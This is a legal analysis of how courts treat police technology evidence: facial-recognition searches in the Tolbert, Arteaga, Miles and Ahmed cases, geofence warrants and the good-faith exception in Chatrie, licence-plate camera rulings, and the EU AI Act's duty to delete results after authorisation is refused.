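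The defence replies that Legg never told the judge where the door led. He described a three-storey building with several apartments and placed its front, west-facing entrance at the northeast corner, which is hard to picture. The police report explaining that the door opens directly into Apartment 1 is dated 21 February, the day after the judge signed the warrant. Under an earlier decision of the same appeals court, a warrant for a building with several units is generally void if police have probable cause for only some of them. The ACLU argues that without paragraph 20, nothing in the affidavit connects the suspect with Apartment 1.

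The defence also disputes the link to the building. Fallon points out that the gunman ran out of the camera's view, so the video doesn't show him going into number 403. At the hearing, the defence said the suspect had gone in and out of number 363 that night.

If the court removes all of paragraph 20, the defence has the better argument. The remaining paragraphs make a fair case for searching somewhere at number 403, but they don't identify the apartment. The State could have fixed this by adding a sentence about the door, if Legg knew about it before he applied.

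The State would do better if the court corrected paragraph 20 instead of deleting it. In a corrected version, Legg would have written that a face search of the shop video produced eight photographs, that the Fusion Center considered Tolbert a likely match, that the result was only a lead, and that Tolbert was on parole at Apartment 1 of the building already under watch. A judge could reasonably have issued a warrant on those facts. The parole address would have supplied the missing apartment number and, because it agreed with the camera evidence, made the match more credible.

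The result may depend on how the court describes the fault. If "identification" was a false statement, *Franks* requires the court to set it aside, and the defence can argue that the court must also set aside the address, because police found it only through the name. If the court found only an omission, it would add the disclaimer and the use of facial recognition to the application, and the warrant might well remain valid. If Legg hid an inference with conscious indifference, *Castagnola* would invalidate the warrant however strong the corrected application was.

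Legg's state of mind is the other point in dispute. He testified that detectives had compared the stills with other images of Tolbert to confirm the match. An officer who had done that and had seen the same man at number 403 may have had no serious doubt that the man was Tolbert. The stray date and the confusion over north and south make carelessness plausible, and carelessness would defeat the claim under *Franks*. A police spokesperson told a reporter that the Fusion Center, not the police, had chosen to use facial recognition, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. That is a weak excuse, because Legg had seen the Clearview results before he applied for the warrant.

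But Legg swore specifically that police had received an identification through the Fusion Center. He actually had an email about a likely match, a report with several faces and a warning that the results were leads. He may have been sure the man was Tolbert, but he had little reason to think the Fusion Center was sure. The defence has a stronger argument here than on probable cause.

### The second exclusion and the second appeal

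After the reversal, the trial judge told both sides to submit proposed findings by 12 November 2025. On 6 January 2026 he excluded the evidence again. According to the ACLU of Ohio, he found that Tolbert had proved that statements in the affidavit were "deliberately false or showed reckless disregard for the truth", and that the rest of the affidavit did not show probable cause. He did not specify whether the statements were deliberate or reckless, and *Franks* did not require him to.

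The State appealed three days later and filed its brief on 17 March. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson, 2026) lists the case as CA-26-116018. These three lawyers filed the brief for the ACLU and its allies on 27 April. The Court of Appeals does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The new findings change the State's task because an Ohio appeals court must accept a trial judge's findings of fact if competent, credible evidence supports them. It then decides for itself whether those facts meet the legal test. Legg's state of mind is a question of fact, and the disclaimer and the email support the judge's view. Whether the rest of the affidavit showed probable cause is a legal question, which the appeals court decides without deferring to the trial judge. The State's best chance is probably to persuade the court that the camera evidence alone was sufficient, or that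 paragraph 20 should be corrected rather than deleted.

A ruling that upheld the warrant on the first of those grounds would settle little about facial recognition, because the court could assume that paragraph 20 was false without deciding what officers must tell a judge about a face search. A ruling for Tolbert would give Ohio police a clearer warning, though the simplest lesson would be to identify a face match as such in the warrant application.

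Losing the pistol and the clothes would seriously weaken the murder case, because prosecutors would be left mainly with film in which nobody can recognise the gunman. They wrote that the first exclusion had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", but this may overstate the damage, since Ohio's Criminal Rule 12(K) requires them to certify something of the kind before they can appeal such an order. They could not rely on the good-faith exception, because it does not protect a warrant obtained with knowing or reckless falsehoods.

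Tolbert could make these arguments only because the prosecutor eventually told his lawyers about the face search.

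## State v. Miles and the duty to disclose a face search

When police use a face match only as a lead, a defendant may learn of the search only if prosecutors disclose it before trial, during discovery. Under the US Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must give the accused important evidence in his favour, including evidence that undermines their own witnesses. New Jersey goes further and lets the defence see nearly everything relevant in the State's file. Its courts have twice had to decide how much information about a face search this includes.

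### The thirteen items in Arteaga

On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, a town in New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his gun. Detectives sent a still from the security video to the state's intelligence centre, which found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD). A detective there chose a new still, compared it with the department's databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager, who was not there during the robbery, then each picked him out of a set of six photographs.

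Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items of information about the search, from the name of the software to its source code. Prosecutors supplied two, the matching photograph and the list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge denied the request for the rest. She reasoned that the State did not control the New York software and that the software had only produced a picture of someone who resembled the robber.

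In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to produce the other eleven items. They reasoned that if the software picks the wrong man, the witness looks through photographs that do not include the robber, so the software's reliability affects the identification. The other candidates might also include the robber. Because the NYPD had run the search at New Jersey's request, it counted as part of the prosecution team, and prosecutors could not simply tell Arteaga to subpoena the material himself.

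But the judges would not exclude the witnesses' identifications. Arteaga had argued that, without the material, the court should bar them as the fruits of an untested technology. The judges replied that the test is whether the identification procedure was too suggestive, and that police reasons for including someone's picture are irrelevant. They found flaws in the procedure, but not serious enough to exclude the identifications. Arteaga had a right to the information, but the court did not say what would happen if he never received it.

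Prosecutors then said they could not supply the information, largely because the match had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). They had not told the appeal judges this. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and the witness who could have supported his alibi had died of COVID-19. He pleaded guilty and went home, so no court examined the software.

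Tamar Lerer of the state's public defender office told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases also claimed to have no information about the technology. Arteaga recalled a stranger in a courthouse cell who hugged him and said he was going home because of the ruling. Some prosecutors may have dropped cases in which they could not make the required disclosures, though one anecdote is weak evidence of that.

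### The search in the Miles investigation

On 5 June 2021 somebody shot and killed Ahmad McPherson on a street in Jersey City. The next day a confidential informant, who had not seen the shooting, watched footage from a street camera two blocks away from it and recognised a man called "Fat Daddy". The informant gave police the man's Instagram name, his girlfriend's address and a description of her car. An officer ran the Instagram profile picture through a facial recognition system belonging to a New York and New Jersey anti-drug programme. The system returned Tybear Miles, and the informant confirmed from a mugshot that he was Fat Daddy. Within days, Miles's sister and his ex-girlfriend recognised him in security images from before the shooting, and a local man recognised "Fat Daddy".

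Nobody has identified Miles as the gunman, and no camera captured the shooting. The State says video shows him walking calmly away with what appears to be a handgun while other men scatter. But a bystander gave police a note saying the gunman's surname was Collins.

Prosecutors handed over four pages of results, which seem to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten in one, and five pictures of him took the first five places in the other. His lawyer, Silberman (2025), pointed out in *Brief on Behalf of Tybear Miles* that the sixth picture in one list does not appear to show a real person. The State reported that the agencies it had asked had no file on the search. The trial judge nevertheless ordered prosecutors to produce all thirteen items from Arteaga's list, and the State appealed.

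### Whether an investigative lead is relevant

The State mainly argued that the search had made no difference. *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey* (Signorelli, 2025) argues that the informant's details would have led officers to Miles without any software. The people who identified him knew him and recognised him in surveillance footage. In Arteaga's case, by contrast, witnesses who did not know the suspect had picked a photograph that the face search supplied. The State also did not plan to mention the search at trial, and Signorelli cited decisions from several other states refusing further disclosure when police used a match only as a lead.

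She also objected that defence lawyers were copying Arteaga's list even though some items were outdated or did not exist. Michael King, an expert who filed his own brief, partly agreed. Signorelli (2025) noted in *Letter in Lieu of Brief* that King thought the source code and the list of facial measurements would not be particularly useful, because humans cannot readily interpret the neural networks in current systems.

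Silberman answered that discovery has no exception for investigative tools. He argued that police must disclose anonymous calls and ballistics hits that no jury will hear about, and that *Brady* would mean nothing if prosecutors had to share only what they planned to use. He accused the State of calling the material irrelevant because the State could not find it. He also warned that a defendant who has to justify each request must reveal his trial strategy. Silberman planned to show that police stopped considering anyone else as soon as the software named Miles.

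The State is probably right that police could have found Fat Daddy without facial recognition, since they had his Instagram name and an address. But the search is still relevant, because a jury may also want to know why police did not investigate the other candidates. Signorelli said the defence could ask the officers that using the list it already had, which effectively admits that the list matters. By December 2025 the State accepted that it should disclose the officer's report, the photograph he submitted and the candidate list, and the Attorney General also favoured disclosing basic information. Disclosure of anything further remained in dispute.

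### What prosecutors must hand over

The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 24 June 2026. Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, rejected the "mechanical application" of Arteaga's list, because what a defendant may see depends on his case. For Miles, the State must identify the tools that police used and show how they used them. The Court's examples cover:

- the software's name, manufacturer, version and year of development;
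- measures of its performance, including published error rates and results in federal government tests;
- information about the database;
- the analyst's report, name and qualifications;
- the original photograph that police submitted and any edited copies;
- the photographs that the software returned as matches, and an explanation of its ranks or scores.

Fasciale wrote that in most cases a fair trial will require at least this kind of basic information. Miles could use it to question the identifications, criticise the investigation or suggest that somebody else was guilty. In one search, the software had ranked seven pictures above his.

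For source code and other trade secrets, the Court adopted a two-step test from *Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software that Fasciale had decided as an appeals judge. Whoever wants to keep the information secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; whether a protective order could safeguard the company's secrets; and any other relevant facts. Miles, unlike Arteaga, had not supplied a detailed expert declaration, and his lawyer told the justices that he did not know how helpful the source code would be. The Court reversed that part of the order but left Miles free to ask again.

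Eleven of the thirteen items survive in some form, so this is less of a retreat from *Arteaga* than it looks. The exceptions are the source code and probably the list of facial measurements, the two items King thought least useful. The greater loss may be unpublished information, such as which images the developer used to train the software and how well it performs on people who look like the defendant. Arteaga's expert considered that information essential, and a defendant may now need to pay an expert before he can ask for it.

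Knapp's *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (2026) reports that civil liberties advocates welcomed the decision. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes it as requiring the State to disclose any use of facial recognition in criminal cases. That goes slightly too far, since the Court tied its order to the facts of Miles's case. The ruling also depends on the defence knowing there was a search. The Jersey City officer recorded his search in a police report. If he had left it out, as the Cleveland detective left facial recognition out of his affidavit, Miles's lawyer might never have known to ask.

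### When the records cannot be found

Signorelli had complained that *Arteaga* gave trial courts little guidance on what to do if the State cannot produce the material. The Supreme Court did not settle this either and left the trial judge to craft a remedy. The judge may well have to do so, because the agencies say they have no file.

The judge could let the defence tell the jury that nobody kept proper records, or he could bar some of the evidence. The obvious evidence to bar is the informant's confirmation of the mugshot, which police obtained through the search. Barring the sister's identification would be harder to justify, because she recognised her brother in security images that had nothing to do with the software. *Arteaga* also suggests that New Jersey judges will be reluctant to exclude identifications over a disclosure dispute.

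An Army court went further in *United States v. Delisfort*, a 2025 case that Signorelli distinguished from Miles's. The government could identify the accused only through a face search. It never gave him the list of other candidates, and it turned over surveillance video only on the eve of trial. The court dismissed the case without prejudice, so prosecutors could bring it again.

### The fire marshal's search in New York

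Disclosure failures also ended a prosecution in Manhattan. Police accused Zuhdi Ahmed, a pro-Palestinian protester, of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli protester at Columbia University in April 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. The NYPD's own software had failed to identify the man in the department's images, so it posted his picture online.

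In *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*, Judge Morales (2025) reconstructed what happened next from emails. On 3 June 2024 a fire marshal ran the posted picture through the fire department's Clearview software, which matched it to a young man in photographs of a 2022 high-school graduation and a prom. A police detective watched a recording of the graduation and soon learned Ahmed's name. The marshal then retrieved Ahmed's driving-licence photograph, which the police could not have obtained without a court order or subpoena. The police altered the length of his neck in the photograph and put it in a photo lineup, from which the complainant picked him. Prosecutors could not adequately explain the alteration.

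Under NYPD policy, officers may compare a face only with arrest and parole photographs unless one of two senior officials approves a wider search. The detective needed that approval to search the open web through Clearview, but he accepted the results when the marshal ran the search. Prosecutors gave conflicting accounts of how the marshal became involved, and the judge thought the emails suggested that the police might have asked for the marshal's help.

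### Why the case against Ahmed ended

Before New York prosecutors can declare themselves ready for trial, they must certify that they have made the required disclosures. Without a valid certificate, the speedy-trial clock keeps running. In Ahmed's case they had 183 days.

Prosecutors disclosed nothing until day 126, although the basic deadline was 35 days. They obtained the emails only after Miles's lawyers noticed the fire department's role in the case and asked about it, though the detective had had the emails all along. Prosecutors sent the fire department two subpoenas but never asked a court to enforce them, and in November 2024 they certified compliance without the department's records. The department eventually produced seven pages showing 24 photographs, though the search appeared to have returned hundreds. Prosecutors never supplied the data that would show how and when the police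 altered the licence photograph.

The prosecutors argued that the subpoenas proved their diligence, but Morales thought they showed a lack of it. New York law classes fire marshals as police officers, and this one had acted as an investigator, so his records legally counted as already in the prosecution's possession. She held the certificate invalid and counted 187 days against the prosecution, four more than the limit. On 17 June 2025 she dismissed the charge, by then a misdemeanour. The Legal Aid Society, which had represented Ahmed, sued the fire department the following month for its facial recognition records.

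Morales granted the speedy-trial motion and treated Ahmed's other motions as moot. She did not exclude the face match, the licence photograph or the complainant's identification. The dismissal did not depend on facial recognition, because she found that late medical records and improperly redacted police disciplinary files would each have invalidated the certificate too. *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, misses the ground of the decision by attributing the result partly to investigative tools that violated policy and law.

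Her ruling therefore does not stop a detective from accepting another fire marshal's Clearview match. If the prosecutors had disclosed everything in the first month, they could have used the same identification at trial, and the defence would have had to challenge it there.

Dismissal, though, helped Ahmed much more than exclusion of the match would have. The prosecution's case rested on the complainant, who had picked him out of the lineup, and a jury could have convicted him without hearing about Clearview. To stop the case by excluding evidence, a judge would have had to bar the identification itself. Ahmed's best argument for barring it would have been the altered photograph, since it affected what the complainant saw. The way police found his name would have been a much weaker argument, as Arteaga's experience shows.

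### Breach of policy and breach of law

The NYPD wrote its own limits on face searches, and its senior officials can waive them. An officer who ignores the limits may face discipline, but the policy does not entitle the suspect to have evidence excluded. American courts generally reserve exclusion for breaches of constitutional rights or cases where a statute provides for it.

The driving-licence photograph raised a more serious problem because state law allows the motor vehicle department to release such photographs only for a few purposes, such as complying with a warrant or subpoena, and police chiefs cannot waive that law. But New York courts do not usually exclude evidence obtained by breaking a statute either, unless the breach also affects a constitutional right. Morales called the access inappropriate but did not decide its legal consequence. For the disclosure dispute, it mattered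 only that the marshal had obtained the photograph through his official position.

The breaches also mattered because the whole case rested on one identification, and a defence lawyer might well have built a defence on the irregular way police had arranged it. That made the fire department's records central to the case and the failure to disclose them more serious. The breaches of internal policy would probably not have led a court to exclude any evidence by themselves, but they helped to end the prosecution.

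A defendant's chances of getting such records depend partly on which agency ran the search. In a Brooklyn case three months earlier, a sixteen-year-old girl accused Muhammad Shah of groping her on a bus. The NYPD's software again found no match, but the federal Department of Homeland Security identified him from a police flyer, and the girl then picked out his driving-licence photograph. In *People v Shah*, Judge Johnson (2025) refused his lawyers' request for details of the software. New York's disclosure law does not bind a federal department, and Johnson thought flaws in the software were irrelevant once the girl had identified him. Johnson contrasted the software with a breathalyser, whose reading is itself proof of the offence.

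The evidence in that case was somewhat stronger than in Ahmed's. Before the face search, the girl had described the man in detail, and police said they had seen him staring at her in the bus video. But Johnson's reasoning would apply equally to a weak case, and it leaves a defendant with little recourse when a federal agency identifies him. The New Jersey court in *Arteaga* treated an outside police force as part of the prosecution team, which should have avoided that result, but Arteaga still never received the material.

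## Chatrie v. United States and the good-faith exception

In *Chatrie v. United States*, police in Virginia told a magistrate how they meant to search Google's records, unlike the Cleveland detective, who left the face search out of his warrant application. The magistrate issued the warrant. A federal judge later found that it violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

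The search in Chatrie was an automated database query and involved no machine learning. The case belongs with the AI cases because the good-faith exception works the same way for any new tool that police use under a warrant.

### From nineteen phones to one suspect

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian a note demanding $100,000. He showed a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. Police could find out nothing more, and on 14 June they applied for a geofence warrant (*Chatrie v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

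Google's Location History service then recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within some 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched it on. Police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union, which took in the church too. The search had three steps, following a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

1. Google gave police the positions, without names, of all phones in the circle between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. There were 19 users.
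2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., outside the circle as well as inside it.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. Police then searched his homes. The evidence against him included a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and his confession. Chatrie asked the trial judge to exclude the location data and all of this evidence as derived from it. After losing, he pleaded guilty and appealed. His sentence was 141 months, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026), a summary by federal public defenders.

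The magistrate had little control over the second and third steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime. Officers first asked for additional data and account details for all 19 users, and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Three of those nine phones had travelled to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

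### What the courts have decided

In 2022 Judge M. Hannah Lauck held that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but that the officers' reliance on it was not objectively unreasonable. Kerr (2022), in *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants*, thought this was the first opinion on such warrants by a federal judge with life tenure. Geofence warrants were routine by then. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

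The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the result twice for different reasons. In 2024 a divided three-judge panel held that police had not conducted a search, since Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of his movements to Google. The full court reheard the case and in April 2025 affirmed Lauck's judgment in one sentence, accompanied by separate opinions that ran to 120 pages, according to the blog post *En Banc Court Affirms Denial of Geofence Warrant Challenge* (2025). The judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, but a majority agreed that the good-faith exception applied.

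On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan relied mainly on *Carpenter v. United States*, which held in 2018 that police need a warrant to obtain a week of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had used. Location History is more precise than those records and also lets police reconstruct the past movements of anyone they choose.

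The government replied that two hours of data reveal little. Kagan answered that a short trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much an officer finds. The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people cannot claim privacy in records they have voluntarily handed to a business, such as a bank. Kagan thought this poorly described phone users whom Google had repeatedly prompted to turn the service on, sometimes warning that their devices would not work correctly without it. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his reason was that the location records were Chatrie's property.

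Police had a warrant, so the ruling did not by itself make the search unlawful. The Fourth Circuit must now decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held the second and third steps invalid, because officers decided for themselves whose movements and names to obtain. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), which supported the government, Kerr considered the first step probably valid and the second unclear.

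The Supreme Court had also declined to consider the good-faith exception, although Chatrie had petitioned it to narrow the exception. It left the Fourth Circuit free to reconsider the question.

### The rule in Leon

The exception comes from *United States v. Leon* (1984). Police had found drugs under a warrant that the lower courts held lacked probable cause, but the Supreme Court admitted the evidence. It reasoned that when an officer obtains a warrant and keeps to its terms, there is no police misconduct to deter. The mistake is the magistrate's, and excluding the evidence would not deter magistrates because they have no stake in whether the prosecution succeeds. The Court therefore asked whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the search was illegal despite the magistrate's approval.

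Justice Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* lists the four situations in which the good-faith exception does not apply. One is when the application contains knowing or reckless falsehoods, which the *Franks* test addresses and the Ohio judge found in *Tolbert*. The others are when the magistrate rubber-stamped the application, when the officer's sworn statement contained too little to support a warrant, and when the warrant's defects were so obvious that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

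Only the last of these gives Chatrie much of an argument. The application described the data, the circle and the three steps, and it explained why the robber's phone might identify him. A reasonable officer might have noticed that the warrant set no criteria for choosing among the 19 users. But Google and law enforcement had designed the procedure together, and no appeals court had yet considered it.

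### Why the exception favours the first users of a new tool

An officer can most easily recognise a plain defect in a warrant when courts have already condemned similar ones. No such rulings exist for a new tool, so almost any warrant will look reasonable, and the first police forces to use the tool will usually keep their evidence. Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) objects that this gives police a free pass. Alito did not object. He thought it nearly impossible for Chatrie to show bad faith, or for other defendants to show it in any officer who had used this type of warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also expects the good-faith exception to apply.

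The argument for the exception is that excluding evidence does not deter honest mistakes. The Virginia officers disclosed their method to a magistrate before using it. Six years later the judges of the Fourth Circuit were still evenly divided on whether it was a search, so the officers can hardly be blamed for not predicting the answer. Excluding the gun, the cash and the confession would probably free an armed robber over a rule that officers had no way of knowing in 2019.

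Critics answer that courts may never settle the rule. A judge who is sure that the officers acted in good faith can admit the evidence without deciding whether the search was legal. The next officer then has no precedent to follow and can also claim good faith. The Fourth Circuit's 2025 decision nearly had this result. After 120 pages of opinions, police in Virginia still did not know whether they needed a warrant for a geofence search. Defendants also have less reason to contest the legality of a search if they will lose either way.

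*Leon* lets judges avoid this problem by deciding the constitutional question before they turn to good faith. Lauck did so, and Kagan cited that part of *Leon* to defend deciding whether there had been a search. But such a ruling may not help the defendant who obtained it. Alito called the majority's opinion advisory for that reason, and Kerr made a similar complaint in the title of a comment he published before the argument, *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (2026). Justice Barrett also dissented, but she did not object to the Court's taking the case.

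The history of geofence warrants gives the critics some support. In July 2025, nine years after the first geofence warrant, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The Supreme Court ruled eleven months later. The ruling still matters because many other apps collect location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep this data. Police who want it now know they will normally need a valid warrant.

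The criticism therefore applies more to judges who skip the legal question than to the exception itself. If the Fourth Circuit holds that officers may not choose for themselves whom to investigate further, detectives there who later draft the same warrant will find it much harder to claim good faith, whereas a ruling only that the 2019 officers acted reasonably would change little.

The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. In October it set the case for argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*).

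### Licence-plate cameras and searches without a warrant

Police often search the records of licence-plate cameras without a warrant. Cameras from Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, photograph passing vehicles, and the company's software reads the plates and stores the time and place of each sighting, so an officer can later look up where a car has been. Without a warrant, the officer has no magistrate's decision to rely on. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court extended the good-faith exception to officers who follow binding appeal-court rulings, but where no such ruling exists, prosecutors usually have to show that looking up the plate was not a search.

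Norfolk, Virginia, has produced the most complete series of decisions. In *Commonwealth v. Bell* (2024), Judge Jamilah LeCruise of Norfolk Circuit Court excluded Flock photographs and a statement from an armed robbery case because police had no warrant. She compared the system to mobile phone tracking. According to Government Technology's *Virginia Judge Rejects ALPR Evidence Without Warrant*, Norfolk police kept using the cameras, and the local prosecutor promised to appeal at the first opportunity.

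A woman accused Ronnie Church of attempted rape, abduction and domestic assault. Church told police which way he had driven home that day. A sergeant had already looked up his car and found three images, taken over about seven minutes, that showed it travelling in a different direction. When confronted with the images, Church said he might have made a U-turn near the police station. LeCruise excluded what Church had said about his route.

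In October 2025 the Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed LeCruise. In *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Ronnie D. Church*, Beales (2025) reasoned that a driver on a public street has no reasonable expectation that others will not see the car. Norfolk had 172 cameras and kept images for 30 days, which Beales considered far less intrusive than the phone records in *Carpenter*. He also criticised LeCruise for speculating about future misuse instead of ruling on the three images in front of her. He cited *Martin*, a federal decision from the Richmond area in which only three of 2,500 photographs showed the defendant's car, and similar rulings from Kansas, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma. According to Stop Flock's *Photos from License Plate Camera Didn't Violate Fourth Amendment*, the same Virginia court also refused to exclude Flock evidence in *Robinson v. Commonwealth*, a theft and firearms case.

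Before *Chatrie*, defendants had little success outside LeCruise's court. The Supreme Court's decision weakens part of the reasoning against them. Beales relied heavily on how little data the sergeant had obtained, whereas Kagan held that the length of the period police choose does not matter when they can pick it from an all-encompassing database. But she also stressed that phones follow people into homes and doctors' offices, and she distinguished an older case, *Knotts*, partly because police there had followed a car on public roads. Prosecutors can argue that Flock likewise tracks cars on public roads.

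### The rulings since Chatrie

On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, excluded Flock evidence against Melisa Kyle in a methamphetamine trafficking case. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she relied repeatedly on *Chatrie*. A deputy had looked up Kyle's car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the system indiscriminate mass surveillance and held that officers need a warrant for some searches of it. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

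A defendant in Alabama, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, promptly asked for the same result. Judge Bill Lewis refused in late November. He found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

The facts explain some of the disagreement between Hill and the Virginia judges, since fifty sightings across several states reveal much more than three in one city. But officers cannot know beforehand how many sightings a search will return, so if legality depended on the number, they would learn only afterwards whether they had needed a warrant. Kagan made a related point in *Chatrie*, that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds. On that view, judges should consider what the whole network can reveal,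 an approach that helps defendants more as the network grows.

The Fourth Circuit may have to decide whether Norfolk's license plate cameras are constitutional. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued to end the city's use of the cameras. Judge Mark Davis dismissed the suit in January because he thought a network of 176 cameras was not extensive enough to violate the Constitution, according to The Record. On appeal, which appears to be undecided, the privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that police can combine the plate records with other data to infer who drivers are and whom they know. Because this is a civil suit with no evidence to exclude, the judges cannot avoid the constitutional question by finding that an officer acted in good faith.

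## The EU AI Act's duty to delete results when authorisation is refused

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires police to get permission for live facial recognition searches and for some searches of recorded footage. Police may start an urgent search without permission, but if the authority then refuses the request, they must stop and delete what they obtained. The Act has no rule on what happens to a suspect they have already arrested because of the search, or to evidence such as a gun found in his bag.

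The Act calls such searches remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their bodily features with a database. A search is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, and "post" otherwise. A search with a short delay still counts as real-time, so police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few minutes.

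### Live identification

Article 5 bans police from using live identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to find missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in a crime that is on the Act's list of serious offences and has a maximum sentence of at least four years. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the full wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

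Each member state decides whether to permit even these uses and needs a national law to do so. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. London's watchlists of some 15,000 people would hardly meet that condition.

A judicial authority, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, must authorise each use in advance. It must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate and goes no further than strictly necessary in time, place and the people it targets. Police must also have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards.

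In a justified emergency, police may start using the system before they have authorisation, provided they request it within 24 hours. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision. If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete "all the data, as well as the results and outputs of that use".

Article 5 expressly requires deletion only when authorisation is refused. If officers never request authorisation, or request it too late, their use of the system is still illegal, but a defendant seeking deletion would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, which requires police to erase data they have processed unlawfully.

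### Identification after the event

Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded images for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authority may be judicial or administrative, as long as its decision is binding and a court can review it. The authority does not have to be independent, which seems to leave room for a prosecutor. After a refusal, police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

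Police need no authorisation when they use the software to identify a possible suspect for the first time, if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This is a large exception, because detectives most often want the software to name an unknown face. Arteaga's case in New Jersey would probably have fallen under it, since the image came from a video of the robbery itself. *Tolbert* is harder to classify because the Cleveland still showed a man in a shop six days after the killing, and only the detectives' judgment that he looked like the gunman linked the image to the offence.

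Where the exception applies, nobody can refuse permission, so the deletion duty never arises. Police still may not run untargeted searches, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. They must also record each use in the case file, which would help defendants whose lawyers otherwise learn of a face search only by luck. Member states may pass stricter laws.

### An arrest on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday

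Suppose that police in a country that permits live use are looking for a man they suspect of murder.

- **Monday, 14:00.** They hear that he may be leaving the city by train and start scanning faces at the main station, without authorisation.
- **Monday, 21:00.** The software flags a traveller. Officers compare him with their photograph, check his papers and arrest him. He has a pistol in his bag.
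- **Tuesday, 11:00.** Police request authorisation, 21 hours after they began.
- **Tuesday, 17:00.** The judge refuses. The tip about the train was too vague, and police had time to ask on Monday afternoon.

Police met the 24-hour limit for requesting authorisation, but because it was refused, they must delete the alert, its score, the image that triggered it and the data the system took from every other traveller. *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines the data to be deleted as whatever the system acquired directly, plus its results and outputs. It excludes input that police lawfully acquired under other laws, so they can keep the photograph of the suspect that they used for the search.

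It is less clear whether the station's own video must be deleted. If police installed cameras for the operation, they must delete the recordings. If the software analysed video that the station lawfully records anyway, the station can probably keep it, and an officer may watch it and recognise the suspect by eye. It is more doubtful whether police could run recognition software over it on Wednesday. Under Recital 95, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the rules on later identification must not be used to get around the limits on live use.

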